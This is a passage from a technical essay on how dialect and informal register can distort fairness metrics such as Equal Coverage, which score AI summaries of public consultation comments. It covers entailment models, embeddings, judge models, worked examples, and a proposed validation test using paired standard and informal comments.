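When writers are grouped by stance, supporters have 3 matches out of a possible 12 and opponents have 1 out of 4. Both groups have a coverage of 0.25, so EC is 0, a perfect score. When the same writers are grouped by register, fluent writers have a coverage of 0.5 and informal writers have a coverage of 0. Each group is 0.25 away from the overall coverage, so EC is 0.25. The formula works correctly in both cases, but grouping by stance doesn't reveal that the summary left out informal writers. None of the five datasets that Li and colleagues used groups writers by register.

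Now suppose all eight comments call the street dangerous, four in standard English and four informally, and the summary's only claim is that the street is dangerous. The entailment model assigns a probability of 0.9 to the standard English comments and 0.5 to the informal ones. With the comments grouped by register, EC is 0.20, even though the summary represents all eight. An officer who saw only the scores, 0.25 for the first summary and 0.20 for this one, couldn't tell that the first summary needs rewriting but this one needs a more accurate entailment model.

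This false alarm can also appear when writers are grouped by stance rather than register. If all six supporters write fluently and both opponents write informally, the same probabilities give supporters a coverage of 0.9 and opponents 0.5, so EC is also 0.20. The scorer's error can also hide a real bias. Suppose all four informal writers made the summary's only claim, but only two of the four fluent writers did. Coverage is then 0.5 for the informal group and 0.45 for the fluent group, and EC is only 0.025.

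### Word overlap and embeddings

*Dialect-robust Evaluation of Generated Text* (Sun, Sellam and colleagues, 2023) tested whether metrics that compare two texts respond more to changes in meaning or to changes in dialect. It paired each original sentence with a version in another dialect and a version with a different meaning. For example, the Indian English version of "as recently as April" is "recently only in April", and the version with a different meaning is "as recently as May". A metric passes if it scores the dialect version as closer to the original. Word overlap fails on this example because the version with the wrong month shares three of the original's four words, while the dialect version shares two.

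The table gives the fraction of cases each existing metric passed. Choosing at random would pass half of them. For Portuguese and Mandarin, the researchers compared human translations into two national varieties.

| Metric | Type | Indian English | Portuguese | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Text overlap | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| chrF | Text overlap | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| YiSi | Neural | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
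| Prism | Neural | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| BLEURT | Neural | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

No metric did better than chance on English by a statistically significant margin, and in Portuguese and Mandarin the overlap metrics usually gave the higher score to text with the wrong meaning. The largest metric that Sun and colleagues trained reached about 0.8 on Portuguese and 0.74 on Mandarin but only 0.57 on Indian English. The English test had hundreds of examples rather than thousands, which may have been too few to detect small improvements. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Machine Translation Metrics on Dialects Without Standard Orthography* (2023) also found that existing metrics handle dialect poorly. It covers two Swiss German dialects, whose spelling varies from writer to writer, as it does in many tweets.

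In these tests, the dialect is in the text that the metric grades, whereas in a fairness measurement it is in the source text. This makes little difference for word overlap and cosine similarity, because both measure what two texts have in common.

*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) reports more encouraging results for embeddings. When a program rewrote standard English in five dialects, the embeddings of the two versions had a cosine similarity above 0.98. Tweets in African-American English and human rewrites in standard English had a similarity of 0.92, compared with 0.41 for unrelated texts. Isolated typing errors also had little effect. Randomly swapping characters at a rate of 5% left a similarity of about 0.96.

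However, a similarity of 0.92 between the two versions doesn't guarantee that they are equally close to the summary, which a fairness metric requires. Suppose the standard version of a comment has a similarity of 0.60 to a summary sentence, an angle of 53 degrees. The dialect version lies 23 degrees from the standard one, so its angle to the summary can be anywhere from 30 to 76 degrees, and its similarity from 0.87 to 0.24. Most comments should fall well inside that range, but even small shifts could matter because the gaps researchers report are also small. In DivSumm, the average gap between dialect groups on shuffled tweets was 0.04.

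BARTScore's results depend on which text it predicts from the other. PerspectiveSumm uses it to predict the summary from a group's comments, so the model only has to predict standard English. Predicting the comments from the summary would produce a large false gap between a group writing in dialect and one writing in standard English. Yang found that nine language models had an average loss 0.56 higher per token on reasoning problems in African-American English than on the same problems in standard English. At PerspectiveSumm's softmax temperature of 0.1, a gap of that size would give the dialect group 0.4% of the summary and the other group 99.6%.

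Register can even change the share that a group is due, because PerspectiveSumm bases that share on tokens. Yang found that tokenizers, which split text into tokens, used about 0.07 more tokens per word for the dialect tweets than for their rewrites. People learning English tend to produce fewer tokens, because they often omit articles and prepositions, as Koul (2026) notes in *Register Bias in Complexity-Based Large Language Model Routing*. Both effects are probably small compared with differences in how much people choose to write, and an evaluator can avoid them by counting comments instead of tokens.

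### Entailment models and classifiers

In *VALUE*, Ziems, Chen and colleagues (2022) measured how well a RoBERTa model performs on African-American English. The model is a smaller version of the one Equal Coverage uses, trained on the same entailment data. A program rewrote several standard test sets in the dialect, and speakers from Atlanta then approved or replaced a sample of the rewrites. In the scores below, entailment and sentiment are percentages correct, and similarity is the correlation with human ratings, multiplied by 100.

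| Task | Standard English | Rewritten by program | Checked by speakers | Checked by speakers, after training on both varieties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 83.6 | 82.8 | 82.1 | 83.3 |
| Sentiment | 94.6 | 92.4 | 92.0 | 93.2 |
| Similarity | 89.4 | 88.5 | 88.2 | 88.5 |

The 1.5-point loss in entailment accuracy doesn't show whether the 0.9 and 0.5 in the false alarm are extreme, because accuracy depends only on which label gets the highest probability. If dialect lowers a comment's entailment probability from 0.9 to 0.6, the label and the accuracy stay the same. But Equal Coverage uses the probabilities themselves, so the comment loses a third of its contribution. No study discussed here measures how much these probabilities fall for informal comments, so the real size of the false alarm is unknown. Training on both varieties may be a remedy, since it recovered most of the lost accuracy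 on entailment (last column).

Some dialect features cause more errors than the average suggests. Ziems and colleagues introduced them one at a time and counted how often a correct answer became wrong. This happened in 5.9% of cases with vocabulary and spelling changes, such as "prolly" for "probably", and in 6.9% with double negatives, as in "He don't have no camera". With the vocabulary and spelling changes, 3.1% of all pairs went from a correct "entailed" to another label. If a third of the pairs were entailed, the changes made the model mislabel about 9% of those. These figures don't apply directly to Equal Coverage, because the dialect was in the claim and not in the text that should support it.

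Differences in length can also bias the measurement. *Answer Bubbles* (2026), a study of AI search that adapts Equal Coverage and uses the same entailment model, warns that the method is sensitive to source length. Only the best-matching chunk of each text counts, so a longer text has more chances to match. If every chunk had an independent 10% chance of matching a claim by accident, a comment with one chunk would match 10% of the time and one with five chunks 41% of the time. Short comments that each fit in a single chunk all have the same number of chances. In a consultation where organizations send ten pages and residents send a paragraph, the metric could make the summary appear to favor organizations.

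The sentiment classifier's error rate rose from 5.4% to 8.0%, a larger loss of accuracy than the entailment model's. This matters when a classifier labels the source texts, as with the Yelp reviews in PerspectiveSumm. Second-Order SPD mostly avoids this problem because its classifier labels the summary's statements, which a language model normally writes in standard English. But it can't detect when a summary misses points made in informal or non-fluent writing, because once a model has rewritten every comment in its own style, a summary sentence no longer shows how the original was written. To measure coverage by register, an evaluator has to trace each summary sentence back to the source.

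### Judge models

An evaluator could instead ask a large language model whether a comment supports a claim. Such a judge should handle slang better than a small entailment model, but it may still be biased. When Koul asked Claude Opus 279 factual questions in three varieties of English, it answered 60% correctly in standard English, 52% in African-American English and 48% in Indian English.

Some of that loss may come from the questions themselves. A program called Multi-VALUE rewrote them using fixed rules, and its output can be ungrammatical. Koul used Claude Opus to remove questions whose meaning had changed. Koul describes Claude Opus as separate from the models under test, but it is one of them. A model that misreads a dialect may also miss changes in meaning, so fluent speakers would be a stronger check.

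Related evidence comes from reward models, which developers train to predict which answers people prefer. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that these models agreed with human preferences about 4% less often on texts in African-American English than on texts in the mainstream variety. Yang tested ten reward models on reasoning problems and found that, on average, they slightly favored standard English in algorithm problems and African-American English in logic and planning problems. If the direction of judge models' bias also depends on the task, an evaluator can't measure the bias once and subtract it from every later score.

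The format of the question could also affect dialect bias. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports in its title that the bias grows when a model compares texts directly. Until someone has tested this on summaries, showing the judge one comment at a time seems safer.

### Tests with known omissions

No published study seems to have tested the fairness metrics by changing only the register of the source text. *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (Ri, Deas and McKeown, 2025) comes closest, testing coverage metrics on summaries with known omissions.

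Annotators marked the main arguments in 50 political texts, and a language model turned these into short key points. The researchers then built 370 summaries, each from a selection of the points. Some summaries also contained points from the opposing side or points with their meaning reversed. A summary that includes three of a text's five key points has a true coverage of 0.6. The table shows how well several metrics recovered the true coverage. The last column is the fraction of pairs in which the metric picked the more complete of two summaries of the same text.

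| Metric | Correlation with true coverage | More complete summary picked |
|---|---|---|
| Judge model (Mistral 7B) | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| BERTScore (recall) | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| ROUGE-L (recall) | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| SummaC (entailment) | 0.03 | 0.49 |

Ri and colleagues conclude that judge models are more reliable than older metrics. The correlation supports this, but BERTScore was better at ranking two summaries of the same text, which is what a council comparing two drafts would need.

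SummaC is designed to detect unsupported content, so its low correlation with coverage is expected. But its correlation with the share of supported points was also close to zero, at −0.02. Equal Coverage may have the same weakness, because Li and colleagues took the idea of splitting sources into chunks from SummaC. Equal Coverage also splits the summary into simple claims, which may help. Ri and colleagues did not vary the register of the source, so their test shows whether a metric detects missing content but not whether it is fair to informal writers.

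### Why the Canadian and US findings need not conflict

Mahajan found that style was related to coverage in the Canadian consultation, while Kim and colleagues found that added errors made almost no difference to summaries of US comments. But the studies measured different features. Mahajan measured brevity and assertiveness, and a short or assertive response may or may not contain errors.

The studies also differ in design. Mahajan compared responses by different people, which may also have differed in content, whereas the error test compared two versions of the same comment. Kim and colleagues found the same contrast in their own results, where better writing did go with higher similarity when they compared different comments. The Canadian summaries also had to fit multiple responses into six sentences, while each US comment got its own summary, so only the Canadian summaries could leave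 out a response because of how it was written.

Neither study tested dialect. *Lost in the Request* (2026) tested AI agents that handle email and found that they did worse on all three benchmarks when requests were in dialect. The researchers attribute part of the drop to variation beyond grammatical slips, which suggests that dialect can cause problems that isolated slips don't. They used every dialect feature at its highest documented density, which they describe as a deliberate worst case, so ordinary dialect writing should cause less trouble.

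### A validation test

Before trusting a metric on informal comments, an evaluator should check that it responds to missing content and not to style. The check needs each comment in two versions with the same meaning, one standard and one informal. The comments must also come from two groups that make different points, so that deleting one group's content does not delete the other's.

Suppose four residents write about safety and four about slower buses, and the summary contains one claim about each topic. The scorer gives a probability of 0.9 when a comment in standard language supports a claim, 0.5 when an informal comment does, and 0 when the comment is about something else.

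1. **Baseline.** With all eight comments in standard English, each group has a coverage of 0.45, the average of 0.9 and 0. EC is 0.
2. **Reword the source.** The evaluator replaces the bus comments with informal versions and leaves the summary alone. The score should not move, but the group's coverage falls to 0.25 and EC rises to 0.10.
3. **Remove content from the summary.** The evaluator restores the standard comments and deletes the claim about buses. The score should get worse, and it does. The safety group now has a coverage of 0.9 and the bus group has 0, so EC is 0.45.

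This metric can detect a complete omission, which changes the score more than four times as much as the change in style does. But a score of 0.10 on a real consultation could come from style alone. Sun and colleagues reason similarly. They consider it too strict to require identical scores for two dialects, and ask only that a change of dialect lower the score less than a change of meaning does.

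Swapping which group's comments are informal shows how much of a coverage gap is due to the scorer. The safety group's coverage is 0.20 higher than the bus group's when the bus comments are informal, and 0.20 lower when the safety comments are. The two differences average 0, so the summary treats both subjects equally and the whole gap comes from register. If the differences were 0.30 and −0.10, they would average 0.10 in favor of safety, and the scorer's effect would still be 0.20. The evaluator needs each group's coverage to calculate this, because EC drops the sign of the difference.

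The same pairs can test a summarizer. The model summarizes a mix of standard and informal comments, and the evaluator scores the summary against the standard versions of all eight comments. The evaluator is never given informal text, so it can't penalize informal writing. Repeating the test with the registers swapped would show whether the model tends to omit points that are written informally.

Several collections could supply the pairs:

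- Multi-VALUE, by Ziems, Held and colleagues (2022), can add up to 189 grammatical features from 50 varieties of English. Speakers checked 92 of its rules and found each at least 81% accurate. But errors build up when several rules change one sentence. Only 66% of the rewritten questions in Indian English were free of errors, about what one would expect from eight changes that are each right 95% of the time.
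- *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) presents REAL-AAE, a collection of 17,479 tweets with versions in standard English and translations back into the dialect. The researchers used both automatic checks and three native speakers to validate it. It starts from real tweets, so it preserves features that rule-based rewrites miss.
- Koul used 37,704 sentences by people learning English, each with a corrected version. These are real errors by real learners, but the sentences come from language-learning material, not from consultations.

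Even careful pairs may not mean exactly the same thing. In African-American English, "He been ate" means that he ate a long time ago, so rewriting it as "He ate" loses information. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that two versions may be equivalent for one purpose and not for another. Fluent speakers should therefore check whether the pairs are equivalent for the purpose of the consultation. For example, if a resident is complaining about how long the council has ignored a problem, a rewrite that omits the duration changes her argument.

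### Where register labels could come from

The validation test needs no labels because the evaluator creates both versions. But checking whether a real summary leaves out informal writers requires someone to decide which comments count as informal.

A consultation could include an optional question asking people to describe their own language background. Ziems and colleagues recruited dialect speakers for Multi-VALUE through similar self-descriptions, then used a short quiz, averaging nine questions, to check that each person's grammar matched the dialect they had named. But this would label the writer and not the text, and someone who speaks a dialect at home may write to the council in standard English.

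Human raters can judge the text directly, as they did in the US study to settle disagreements about writing quality. This is slow, and raters can disagree even about their own dialect. For VALUE, speakers of African-American English judged whether rewritten sentences made sense, and their agreement was only 0.26 by Krippendorff's alpha.

A program would be a cheaper way to group comments by writing style, but readability formulas are a poor choice. Koul found that the Flesch–Kincaid formula often rated learners' sentences as more complex than the corrected versions, partly because missing punctuation makes sentences look longer. Detecting specific features of the writing is a better option. *Natural Language Processing for Dialects of a Language* (2024), a survey, describes models that learn to recognize individual dialect features from pairs of sentences. An evaluator could group comments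 by the number of these features per 100 words, without claiming to know who wrote them.

Errors in the labels make a real omission look smaller. In the miss at the start of this section, there are equal numbers of fluent and informal writers, and EC by register is 0.25. If 20% of the labels in each group are wrong, the measured gap shrinks to 60% of its true size, and EC falls to about 0.15. The errors may also depend on the scorer's weaknesses. If the labeler and the scorer are similar models, the labeler may label a comment informal for the same reasons that the scorer fails to match it. The informal group would then have low coverage because of how it was labeled.

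Inferring a dialect can also expose people. In the United States, labeling a comment as African-American English is a rough guess at the writer's race, and public comments often carry the writer's name. Such guesses are easy to make. Yang trained a simple classifier on the internal states of nine language models, and it told African-American English from standard English with at least 99% accuracy. The classifier had to separate matched versions of the same reasoning problems, so it would probably do worse on ordinary comments, but an agency could still try to sort its commenters by dialect.

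Researchers can limit the harm of labeling by labeling features of the text instead of the person's identity, keeping the labels separate from names, and publishing only group totals. They should also keep the labels out of the summarizer's prompt, since Kim and colleagues found that even a job title can slightly change a summary. A council that doesn't want to label anyone could reword a random half of its comments, have the model summarize the full set with and without the rewording, and check whether the same arguments appear in both summaries.
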